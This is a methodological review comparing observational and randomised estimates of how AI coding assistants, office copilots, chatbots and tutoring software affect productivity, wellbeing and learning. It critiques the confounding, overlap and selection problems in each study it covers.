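The benchmark trial has a weakness, because its two groups differ by more than chance should produce. Highly engaged users owned 49.5% of the devices that received the feature, compared with 44.9% of the others. One region supplied 14.3% of the first group and 12.3% of the second. Young and Dillon apply the usual rule that a difference below 0.1 standard deviations is acceptable, and only one characteristic exceeds that limit. But 11,475 devices received the feature, so chance should produce differences of only about 0.01 standard deviations, and the regional difference is about six times that.

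The feature cannot have moved anybody to another region, so something besides a simple lottery probably influenced which devices received it. Devices that were online more often may have been more likely to get the update, but this is a guess. Young and Dillon adjusted the trial's results for the covariates, which cut the estimated effect on the general outcome from 0.433 to 0.205. Their benchmark therefore relies on the same method and covariates as the estimate it is supposed to check. After trimming, the trial's unadjusted effect was 0.309, and the observational estimate of 0.206 is also within the margin of error of that figure. The observational estimate still agrees with the trial, but the agreement is less impressive than the near-identical figures of 0.205 and 0.206 suggest.

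It is also unclear when Microsoft measured device use. Young and Dillon's text refers to the weeks before the study, but their list of variables refers to "the 2-week period". If that means the two weeks of the study, the feature could have changed how much people used their devices, and adjusting for use would remove part of the feature's effect from both estimates.

### Five methods that agreed on a wrong figure

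All five methods estimated that the feature reduced the outcome it was meant to change by about 54 percentage points, but the trial found a reduction of 43. The adjusted estimates were very close to the raw difference. The usual sensitivity analysis also rated this result as much more robust than the accurate one for the general outcome.

Young and Dillon suspect that one or more confounders are missing. The product team had recorded the covariates it uses in many analyses, which may suit a general measure of performance but omit whatever drives this outcome. Among devices with the feature, the covariates hardly predicted the outcome. Given one device with the outcome and one without, the best model would have correctly identified the one with the outcome 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

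The published averages also suggest that the feature may have had a larger effect on users who chose it. Devices without the feature had the outcome 98.6% of the time in both samples. The discrepancy comes from devices with the feature, which had the outcome 60.1% of the time in the trial and 45.4% of the time where users had chosen it. If the feature had lowered the figure by 43 points for these users too, about 12% of their devices would have lacked the outcome even without the feature, compared with 1.4% of everyone else's. A missing confounder would have to be very strong to produce such a gap.

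The feature may have a larger effect on devices whose owners wanted it. Some owners had been using it for months, and those who disliked it could have switched it off before the study began. The trial cannot test this explanation, because Microsoft excluded every device whose user had already opted in. If the explanation is right, 54 points could be close to the effect on volunteers, but it would still overstate the effect a company could expect from giving the feature to everybody.

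Workers who seek out an assistant may likewise gain more from it than colleagues who receive it from their manager, for reasons that no log records. An estimate based on volunteers would then exaggerate what the firm would gain by buying everyone a licence, even if it were accurate for the volunteers.

### Ranking devices by the size of the effect

Young and Dillon also asked whether the observational data could show which devices the feature affected most. They found no sign in either sample that the effect on the general outcome varied between devices, but the effect on the targeted outcome did vary. They used the trial to group devices by hardware, time in use and manufacturer, then estimated the effect in each group from the observational data, which reflected users' own choices.

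| Group | Trial | Users' own choice | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall | 46 points | 56 points | 10 points |
| Smallest fall | 23 points | 41 points | 19 points |

The observational estimates ranked the groups correctly but were all too large. An analyst without the trial would also have found most of the same characteristics important. This is encouraging for a company that wants to give a fixed number of licences to the people who will benefit most.

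The observational estimates are less helpful for deciding how many licences to buy. Their error was nearly twice as large for the least affected group as for the most affected, so they made the groups look more alike than they were. If a change of 30 points justified the cost, the least affected group would qualify under the observational estimate but not under the trial result. The evidence on ranking comes from one outcome and a few broad groups, so it does not show that such methods can rank individual users.

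### A match that nobody seems to have tried

Like the advertising study, the Windows study included propensity-score matching but no expert ranking. The data are public, so another team could add a ranking, but nobody appears to have published one. The team would have to hide the outcomes until the match was final and choose an expert who had not read the published results.

Microsoft's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to rank the variables by importance. An outsider could reasonably rank time in use above region, but would not know whether "Manufacturer 5" matters for an unnamed feature. Contestants in the 2016 simulation contest had the same problem with their unnamed columns. Someone who knows what the feature does, probably at Microsoft, would have to rank the variables.

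The test would be more informative for the targeted outcome than for the general one. With one-to-one matching of the 18,585 devices with the feature that remain after trimming, the standard error for the general outcome would be about 0.08, similar to the trial's. The matched estimate would have to be off by about 0.2, roughly the whole effect, before its difference from the trial became statistically significant. The targeted outcome has a much larger effect and a known error of 11 points, so it would show more clearly whether an expert can do better with the same columns. If an unrecorded confounder caused that error, the expert will probably fail too.

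### From ads and Windows to assistants

The lessons about technique should apply to an assistant's logs. Analysts can trim, tune and compare predictive accuracy in the same way for any product, and untuned models can produce absurd estimates from any log. Early adopters of any product are also likely to be unusual. *Causal Inference in Repeated Observational Studies* (2015) followed 10.5 million eBay users who could upgrade to new versions of a product when they liked, and found that simple estimates of the upgrades' effects were "hugely misleading".

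Windows users chose the feature once and left it on, so stable characteristics such as heavy use may explain much of the choice. People open an assistant many times, often because of that day's work. They are more like the shopper whose interests change after the researchers have recorded them, because a new project can both prompt someone to use the assistant and change how much they finish. An employer that gives licences to the workers it expects to benefit most would be selecting users much as Facebook's auction does but, unlike Facebook, could easily record how it chose them.

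The outcomes differ more. Facebook and Microsoft recorded theirs automatically and in the same way for everybody. A firm may have comparable figures for tasks finished, but rarely for the quality of the work, and a usage log contains almost nothing on learning or wellbeing. None of these benchmarks shows how well adjustment works for such outcomes.

Most employers also have far fewer people to study. With 10,000 workers instead of 445,286 devices, standard errors would be nearly seven times as large. The doubly robust estimate for the general outcome would have a standard error of about 0.37, larger than the effect of 0.21. A firm of that size might detect a large gain in output from an assistant, but would probably miss side effects as small as this one.

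## Studies of AI assistants for coding and office work

Most studies that use an assistant's logs concern programmers, whose work leaves a detailed record. Researchers usually count commits, which are saved changes to code, or pull requests, which are sets of commits that a team can review and merge into shared code. Most recent studies compare people or projects with their own past, and few compare users directly with non-users. Comparing people or projects with their own past accounts for differences that stay constant, such as skill, but not for the deadlines and changes of task that lead someone to open an assistant one week and not the next.

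### The same engineer in different weeks

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks of 2025. They counted each engineer's weekly interactions with Copilot and compared weeks of low, moderate and high use with the same engineer's weeks of no use. Their model also adjusts for changes that affected the whole organisation in a given week, and for the hours the engineer spent in coding software and in a web browser that week. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of low use than in weeks of no use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 41% more in weeks of high use.

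A productive week could raise both Copilot use and output without any help from Copilot, so the researchers ran several checks. Use of the separate Copilot for Word, Outlook and other office programs, a tool that should not produce code, hardly predicted pull requests. An engineer's use of the coding Copilot predicted only 1–2% more pull requests from teammates, so team-wide deadlines are unlikely to explain the link between Copilot use and output. Neither check rules out personal deadlines, which might not affect teammates or office work.

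The number of reviews engineers gave colleagues also rose with Copilot use. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that engineers were not simply reviewing less to write more. However, both kinds of work would also rise in a week when an engineer was unusually motivated, which is one of the explanations the researchers say they cannot rule out.

Measuring use by interactions adds to the difficulty. Copilot offers suggestions as people type, so an engineer who writes more code for any reason will record more interactions. Counting days of use instead gave a gain of 54% in the weeks of heaviest use, but that count depends more than interactions do on how many days the engineer spent coding.

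### Coding time as a result of using Copilot

Busy weeks tend to bring more coding, more Copilot use and more pull requests. An analyst who ignored coding time would credit Copilot with the output of the extra hours. But Copilot can also change how long coding takes, so coding time may itself be partly a result of using Copilot. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge this and call their estimate an efficiency effect, meaning the change in pull requests at a given amount of coding time. They argue that it may understate the full effect because it leaves out the time Copilot saves.

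The estimate can also overstate the full effect. Suppose an engineer has four pull requests to finish in an ordinary week and six in a busy one, and each takes her 5 hours of coding. Copilot cuts this to 3 hours 20 minutes, and she spends the time she saves in meetings. She still finishes four or six, so Copilot adds no pull requests. But she codes for 20 hours both in an ordinary week without Copilot and in a busy week with it. Comparing weeks with 20 hours of coding therefore gives four pull requests without Copilot and six with it, an apparent gain of 50%.

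Copilot made each coding hour 50% more productive in this example, so the figure is right as a measure of efficiency, but it would mislead an employer who expected 50% more finished work. Heilman and colleagues note that their estimate is a lower bound on the extra output only if engineers do not move the saved time to other work. They do not discuss that weeks with equal coding time can have unequal workloads. If Copilot lengthened coding, for example by giving engineers more suggestions to check, adjusting for coding time could hide a real gain. Also publishing the estimate without this adjustment would show how much the result depends on it.

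### A rollout of command-line agents

A second Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), does leave coding time out. It examined Claude Code and Copilot CLI, which carry out coding tasks in several steps from a text terminal. The treated group used either tool between 5 and 11 January 2026, and the comparison group consisted of engineers who never used either. Engineers in both groups had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout.

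The researchers used a synthetic control, which predicts what the adopters would have done without the tools. They randomly divided the non-adopters into ten groups and fitted a model of how the adopters' daily output moved with that of the groups, using 461 days of data from before the rollout. They then used the model and the groups' later output to predict the adopters' output up to the end of April. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

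This method accounts for trends and seasons that affect everyone, but not for changes that affect only adopters, such as a new project that starts in January. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found an effect of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. The estimate is reassuringly close to zero, but the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable error, and a test on October cannot rule out a project that began in January.

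The choice of comparison group may also have raised the estimate. Engineers counted as non-adopters only if they had not used either tool months later. Someone who moved from coding to planning in February would have had less reason to try a coding agent and would also have merged less code. Early studies of statins had a similar flaw because they grouped patients by their later behaviour.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared the same engineers across different weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks without any, and 50% more in weeks with at least five days. The researchers treat these figures as associations, because engineers may use the agents most when their tasks are easier.

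Their analysis of who adopted the tool is useful for planning a match. Among engineers who could use Copilot CLI, the strongest predictor of trying it was use by others under the same manager's manager. If more than a quarter of that group already used it, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high. Few assistant logs would include this variable, and it is unclear whether analysts should adjust for it. If colleagues' use only spreads awareness of the tool, it works like the invitation email in the earlier example, and adjusting for it could magnify hidden bias. But if those colleagues also share a growing project, their use is a proxy for a real confounder. An expert who knows the teams could help decide whether to adjust, whereas colleagues' use would improve a model's predictions of adoption in either case.

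### Four estimates from one mandate

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but this increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company.

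Before adoption, early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than other developers. The researchers therefore used several methods to compare each developer's output before and after adoption, with colleagues as a comparison group to estimate what else was changing. The percentages below are converted from the logarithmic estimates.

| Method | Increase in pull requests after adoption |
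|---|---|
| Developer's own average, with one general shift after the mandate | 42% |
| Developer's own average, with a separate shift for every calendar month | 22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna, which uses only people who have not yet adopted as comparisons | 18%, not significant |
| Borusyak imputation, which also uses only people who have not yet adopted | 14%, borderline |

All four methods use the same logs, so an unrecorded burst of enthusiasm when developers adopted AI would affect all four estimates. The gap between the 42% and 14% estimates comes largely from differences in how the methods adjust for the company's steep rise in output in early 2026. In the methods with lower estimates, more of that rise is attributed to the time period and less to each developer's own use of AI.

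The researchers argue that the last two methods understate an effect that grows with use. Their main estimate, a 46% gain at the usage levels of April 2026, comes from a model that includes this growth. They may be right, but they acknowledge that developers who write more code also accumulate more AI-written lines, so part of the growth is automatic. The comparison group was also small by then, with only 36 developers working without AI after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's logs missed some AI users, which would make the estimates too low.

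The first two models could also overestimate the effect because they count any month without logged AI use as untreated, even after a developer has adopted the assistant. A developer who spends a month designing a system will submit few pull requests and have little reason to open a coding assistant. The difference in pull requests between that month and others then appears to be an effect of the assistant, when it comes from the kind of work the developer was doing.

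A company using only the first method would have reported a precise and highly significant gain of 42%. Results from the other three methods show that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison, though they don't prove it wrong.

### A propensity model that predicts too well

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied open-source projects instead of individual developers. They counted a project as treated from the month of its first pull request by a coding agent. For each treated project, they looked for up to three untreated projects with the same main programming language and a similar propensity score. They estimated the scores with a logistic regression on each project's age and past activity, including six monthly values to capture recent trends. They then compared how the matched groups changed over time.

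Projects with no earlier sign of AI tools made 36% more commits after adopting an agent. Projects that already used an AI-enabled code editor made 3% more, which was not statistically significant. Code complexity rose in both groups, by about 35% and 43%.

The propensity models had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen adopter than to a randomly chosen non-adopter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A high AUC is desirable for predicting who will adopt, but it is a warning sign in a causal comparison because adopters can only be compared with non-adopters who had similar scores. At an AUC of 1, every adopter scores higher than every non-adopter, so no such comparison is possible.

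The better the model separates adopters from non-adopters, the fewer comparable non-adopters there are. As a rough estimate, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width on the model's logarithmic scale, about 2.3% of non-adopters score as high as the average adopter at an AUC of 0.92, and only about 0.05% do at 0.99. Agarwal and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 candidate projects a month, which might include about 235 with scores that high at an AUC of 0.92 and 5 at 0.99.

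The large pool does help, since a few good matches may be enough. The high values may also arise partly because the models separate active projects from dormant ones, in which case the values would be weak evidence about overlap among active projects. But the comparison projects that remain after matching are unusual. They looked very likely to adopt an agent but did not, perhaps because their maintainers distrusted AI or were about to leave. Among projects that already used an AI-enabled editor, matching left only 73 comparison projects for 117 adopters. Plotting the scores of both groups and trimming where they do not overlap would show which adopters the estimate applies to.

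Among projects that already used an AI-enabled editor, code complexity was significantly higher than in the comparison group two months before the first agent appeared. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning, but do not think they are widespread enough to show a clear violation of their assumptions. They also required treated projects to have at least ten pull requests from agents, which excludes projects that tried an agent and soon gave up. The estimated gain in commits is therefore probably larger than the gain across all projects that try one.

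### Coarsened matching on three covariates

Coarsened exact matching is closer to the expert-prioritised approach, because the analyst chooses which covariates must agree. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) used it in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* to check their study of Copilot's first release, a preview in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers could not see who used Copilot, so they compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects written mainly in the supported languages with 1,095 written in others, before and after the release.

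As a check, they matched projects on three measures of earlier activity: lines of code added, commits and pull requests. The match kept 2,510 of the 2,755 projects. Matching raised the estimated gain in commits from 4.1% to 5.2% and lowered the estimated gain in pull requests from 4.3% to 3.9%.

This agreement is weak evidence. The main analysis already subtracts each project's own average, so matching projects on their past level of activity corrects for little more. A more serious risk is that Python projects would have grown faster than C# or Java projects in 2021 and 2022 even without Copilot. Matching on past activity cannot remove that difference, because the treated projects all use one set of languages and the others all use another. The match was also easy to achieve because it used only three covariates, far fewer than in the Chilean school data, where the same technique found matches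 for almost nobody.

In a separate analysis without matching, Xu and colleagues found that the most active quarter of contributors made 19% fewer commits after the release and reviewed more of other people's code. The paper gives the drop in their commits relative to other contributors as 42.9%, but the published coefficient of −0.357 corresponds to a drop of 30%.

Estimates from larger samples vary even more. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined usage records with a matched sample drawn from more than 100,000 GitHub developers, and found cumulative gains in commits of 40% from autocompletion, 140% once interactive agents arrived and 180% with autonomous agents. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 80 million commits, up to the end of 2024, that associated AI use with only 2.4% more commits.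 That analysis covers earlier tools and had to infer AI use from the code itself, which can lead to misclassification. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* also found much smaller gains in released software than in commits, so estimates based on commits can greatly overstate the gain in software that reaches users.

### Randomised trials of two Copilots

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, pooled three trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The companies randomised either which developers got access or when they got it. Among 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

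The large standard error comes partly from low take-up. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who were offered Copilot signed up. As in the Facebook advertising trials, the researchers essentially divided the effect of the random offer by the amount it raised use. If an offer raised use by only 25 percentage points, this would multiply the standard error by four. Output also varied widely, since many developers completed no pull requests in a typical week.

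| Study | Treatment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman and colleagues | A week of heavy Copilot use | Same engineer's weeks without it, at equal coding time | 41% more pull requests |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early use of a command-line agent | Prediction based on engineers who never used one | 24% more |
| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Use of an AI coding tool | Developer's own past and colleagues | 14% to 42% more |
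| Xu and colleagues | Project in a language that Copilot supported | Projects in other languages | 4% more |
| Cui and colleagues | Use of Copilot | Developers without access, chosen at random | 26% more |

The trials' 95% interval, about 6% to 46%, contains every estimate in the table except the one from Xu and colleagues, who measured the effect of making the tool available to some contributors rather than the effect of using it. All four estimates from the mandate study fall within the interval, even though they differ by a factor of three. The trials are therefore good evidence that Copilot helped, but their interval is too wide to show which observational method came closest. The trials tested the autocompletion tools of 2022 and 2023, and the agents of 2026 may have a different effect.

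The largest office trial gives more precise estimates. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms, half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word. Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who used the assistant in at least half the weeks because they had a licence spent 3.6 fewer hours, a fall of 31%. The second estimate relies on the assumption that less frequent use made no difference, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time. The trial found no significant change in time spent in meetings, and its logs do not measure the quality of the work.

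The trial also shows that logs of earlier work are poor predictors of how often people will use an assistant. Workers' earlier email, meetings and document activity explained 11.8% of the variation in how often licence holders used Copilot, while their firm alone explained 25.6%. An expert would therefore have been right to insist on comparing people within the same firm. Firm and past behaviour together still left about 70% of the variation unexplained. Some of this may be chance, which would not bias the comparison, but much of it could come from motives that also affect how people work.

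### Developers who decline to work without AI

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in February that randomised trials of assistants are becoming harder to run. In its trials, developers list tasks from their own open-source projects, and AI use is randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. In the first trial, in early 2025, allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer. A second trial, begun that August, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time among ten developers returning from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, but neither result was statistically significant.

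METR regards the new figures as unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have put off others.

Randomisation cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose ten tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%, but if a developer withholds those four tasks, the trial will estimate 10%. That estimate is correct for the submitted tasks but understates the saving across all the developer's work. Similarly, an observational estimate from a trimmed sample applies only to the people who remain.

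Developers' own estimates are not a reliable measure of AI's effect on their work. Respondents to a survey published in May (METR, 2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that the highest answers are exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew of earlier gaps between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest answers of any group.

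### A forced switch and voluntary upgrades

Outside events sometimes take an assistant away from people who would have kept using it, as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT did in 2023. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. During the suspension, most of the first group's pull requests named Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a coding benchmark.

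The outcome was the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised it by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also studied 1,208 developers who chose to switch at one of five other model upgrades. Their merge rate fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2).

The suspension is the stronger design because developers did not choose its timing. Developers who upgrade voluntarily may do so at the start of a difficult project, whereas the suspension interrupted easy and difficult projects alike. The comparison is still weak evidence about the bias in voluntary upgrades. If the two estimates are independent, a 95% interval for their difference is about −0.7 to 5.3 points. The estimates also concern different models, so a difference would not have proved bias.

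The merge rate had little room to rise, since it was already about 93% among Fable 5 users before the release and 95% among those about to upgrade. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developers who opened them, so the measure mostly records whether developers accepted their own work. Hua also counted merged pull requests per week, which have no such ceiling, and found a change of 2.4% after the upgrades, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%. A 10% gain would matter to most employers, so the title's claim that developers did not get more work done is too strong, although the results are evidence against a large gain. The study also doesn't measure the value of having an assistant at all, because the developers could switch to another good model.

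### A comparison that nobody has published

No published study appears to have applied both expert-prioritised matching and machine-learning adjustment to an AI assistant's usage logs. The coding studies above come closest to the matching approach, using a logistic propensity score or three coarsened covariates, but they do not compare a full expert ranking with flexible prediction models. There is therefore no direct evidence of how often the two approaches agree for AI assistants, or of whether their estimates are correct when they agree.

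Pooling the existing studies would not fill the gap. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 16 estimates for programmers and finds an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. Sampling noise accounts for only about 1% of the variation between the estimates, so the rest reflects differences in tools, tasks, people and methods. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in this literature and found that a typical study uses five.

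The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial already has most of what is needed to test the two methods directly. Licence holders chose how often to use the assistant, and Microsoft had recorded their behaviour for months beforehand. One team could match regular users with other licence holders on covariates ranked by experts, while another applied double machine learning to the same people. Both could then compare their estimates with the trial's figure of 3.6 hours of email a week, much as Gordon and colleagues did with advertisements at Facebook. The teams would need to fix their methods without looking at the outcomes, and to account for the assumption in the trial's analysis that occasional use has no effect.

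## Studies of AI, wellbeing and learning

Usage logs contain almost nothing about wellbeing. Tutoring logs also measure learning poorly, because a student who answers correctly with help may be unable to do so alone. Researchers therefore have to add a questionnaire or an exam, or infer people's state of mind from what they write.

Cause and effect are also harder to tell apart. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot for hours, so heavy use can be a result of loneliness as well as a cause of it, a problem called reverse causation. In education, the bias can go either way. Students who are stuck may ask a tutor more questions, which makes the tutor look harmful, while keen students practise more, which makes it look effective. An analyst with only the log may not know whether an estimate is too high or too low.

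### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied users of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or romantic partner. They had no usage log, so they used Reddit posts. They found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the app's main forum. They took each person's first post in any Replika forum as the start of treatment and collected all of that person's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after.

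The study had three comparison groups:

- people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini;
- people who posted in forums about Amazon's or Google's voice assistants;
- people who posted in forums about films or cute animals and not about AI.

The researchers adjusted for activity on Reddit, the 500 most common words in users' posts, the share of words in psychological categories, and earlier signs of grief, loneliness and poor mental health. They estimated propensity scores with a logistic regression, divided the scores into 100 bands, and kept the 70 bands that had enough people from each group. This left 1,984 Replika users, or 57% of the original group. The largest standardised difference between the groups fell from 0.42 to 0.23. This was below the researchers' own limit of 0.25 but above the stricter limit of 0.20 that Keele and Grieve cite.

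They then estimated effects both as the percentage gap between the matched groups and by difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change over time from the treated group's change. The difference-in-differences figures appear to be in percentage points of all posts.

| Language in posts | Against other chatbots | Against voice assistants | Against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
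| Loneliness, matched gap | 91% | 106% | 63% |
| Loneliness, difference-in-differences | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts, matched gap | 52% | 28% | 38% |
| Suicidal thoughts, difference-in-differences | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Depression, matched gap | 6% | −5%, not significant | 15% |
| Depression, difference-in-differences | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |

Loneliness and suicidal thoughts rose relative to every comparison group with both methods. The two methods gave different results for depression when the comparison group was voice assistant users.

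The large percentages for loneliness come mostly from a fall in the comparison groups' scores, which dropped by 0.30 to 0.47. Replika users' own score hardly changed (0.03, on a scale the table does not define). Matching may have contributed to the comparison groups' fall. Selecting ChatGPT users who wrote about loneliness as often as Replika users did favoured people who had just had an unusually lonely year, and many of them would have written about it less the next year anyway. Suicidal language, however, did rise among the Replika users themselves, by 0.12.

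### A death the month before

A recent bereavement could lead someone to download Replika and also make them lonelier. The covariates include language about grief, but many people do not write about a death on Reddit. They may also not mention a break-up, an illness, a lost job or the start of therapy. In interviews for the same study, one participant described choosing a chatbot character who resembled a partner who had died, and others said they had started using one during periods of loneliness or remote work.

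Difference-in-differences cannot remove the effect of an event that happens just before adoption, and neither can the coding studies' comparisons of people with their own past. Suppose 2% of a man's posts express loneliness until his wife dies, and 8% do so afterwards. A month after her death, he writes his first post about Replika. His average is 2.5% for the year before that post and 8% for the year after, so Replika appears to raise the share by 5.5 percentage points even if it had no effect on him. If one Replika user in ten were in this position and nobody in the comparison group were, the false effect would be 0.55 points, about as large as the published estimates. The estimates from both of the researchers' methods would contain this error.

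Using the first post about Replika as the start date is a further weakness. Some people had probably used the app for months by then, so part of its effect may fall in the "before" year. The phrase "my Replika" also selects people who became attached to the app and leaves out many who tried it and gave up.

### Heavy use of ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, had access to the ChatGPT usage log itself. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* combines an analysis of ChatGPT use with a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

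For the log analysis, Phang and colleagues compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with randomly chosen voice users. Users counted as heavy once they had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any one day. Language models scanned more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, and about 4,000 users answered a short survey. Heavy users' conversations showed more signs of emotion on every measure, in some cases more than twice as often. But the platform does not record users' gender or events in their lives, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the chatbot or life events caused the growing emotional use they saw in a small group.

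In the trial, 981 people completed 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They did not randomise how long people used it. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the study, even after adjustment for their loneliness at the start. Each extra minute of daily use appears to go with 0.03 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. Heavier users also socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. Adjusting for loneliness at the start addresses the simplest kind of reverse causation, in which lonely people use chatbots more, but a break-up in the second week, for example, could still increase both loneliness and use.

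Both parts of the project therefore link heavy use to signs of dependence, but they estimate different things. The log analysis compares extreme voice users with ordinary ones, mainly on what they say to ChatGPT. The trial compares paid volunteers who used it for somewhat more or less time, on what they report about their lives. The trial does not confirm the log analysis on this point, because people in both parts chose how much to use ChatGPT, so both comparisons are observational.

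The trial did, however, assign voice at random. In an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, most signs of emotion were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. The trial found no clear evidence that voice made users' conversations more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. Some of the difference between the two results may instead come from the trial's artificial setting, since people may be less open with a voice they did not choose.

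The trial also found that, at equal amounts of daily use, people assigned to the engaging voice were 0.03 points less lonely than those assigned to text. This comparison leaves out part of the voice's effect, because the voice also led people to use ChatGPT for 1.8 minutes a day longer. If each minute of daily use really adds 0.03 points of loneliness, the extra time adds 0.05, which more than cancels the benefit. The "initial" scores for dependence have a similar problem, because the researchers took them after a week of use.

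The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people more or less lonely. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% did not complete the trial, which could bias its comparisons if their reasons for leaving differed between groups.

### Thirty minutes of maths a week

Companies that sell educational software often report results for students who use it as recommended. In *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Hill (2022) studied a maths practice site that their employer, Khan Academy, offers to schools. Their data covered 181,000 students in 2020–21, before Khan Academy introduced its AI tutor. Students who used the site for at least 30 minutes a week, as recommended, improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than those who used it for less than 15 minutes.

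These students were unusual, since only 5% reached 30 minutes. Growth in reading scores also rose with use of the maths site, although maths practice should do little for reading. Grimaldi and colleagues recognised this as a sign of hidden confounding and subtracted the reading gap from the maths gap to get their figure of 0.26. This correction works if the hidden causes affect both subjects equally. But teacher, school and district accounted for 57% of the variation in use, and a maths teacher who sets aside a weekly lesson for the site may also teach maths unusually well, which would barely affect reading.

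THE Journal's *NWEA Study* (2022) gave a less careful public account, comparing students who met the recommendation with students who never used the site, whose scores were below the expected level. Grimaldi and colleagues had left non-users out of their main comparison because these students differed too much from the others at the start, and some may have lacked a computer or internet access.

Even if the estimates are entirely causal, they do not measure what a school would gain from a licence. Another 9% of students used the site for 15 to 29 minutes a week, with an estimated gain of 0.15. If lighter use has no effect, the average gain across everyone offered the site is 0.05 × 0.26 + 0.09 × 0.15, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Take-up can be even lower. LA School Report describes an AI tutoring programme whose students averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in another,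 although schools expected two 30-minute sessions.

### Random assignment to an AI tutor

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. They randomly chose which grades would use it in compulsory sessions for students who were behind in maths. Because the sessions were compulsory, these students averaged about 30 minutes of practice a week, an amount only 5% of students reached in the earlier study.

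Students in the chosen grades gained 0.06 standard deviations a year more than the others, and 0.08 in the second year. This is much less than the earlier study's 0.26, but the figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one is in standard deviations of growth, which varies less between students than test scores do. If growth varies half as much, 0.26 becomes 0.13 on the trial's scale. The trial's control group also used other practice software in 14 of the 18 schools. The gap between the two results is therefore not a measure of the earlier study's hidden bias.

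In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a third figure from the trial, 0.14. The researchers obtained it by dividing the second-year effect of 0.084 by 0.61, the average share of the year that students in the chosen grades spent in the remedial programme. This calculation assumes that students stop benefiting once they leave the programme, so 0.14 is too high if they keep some of what they gained. Khan wrongly says that the researchers obtained the figure by isolating the students who stayed in the programme for the whole second year.

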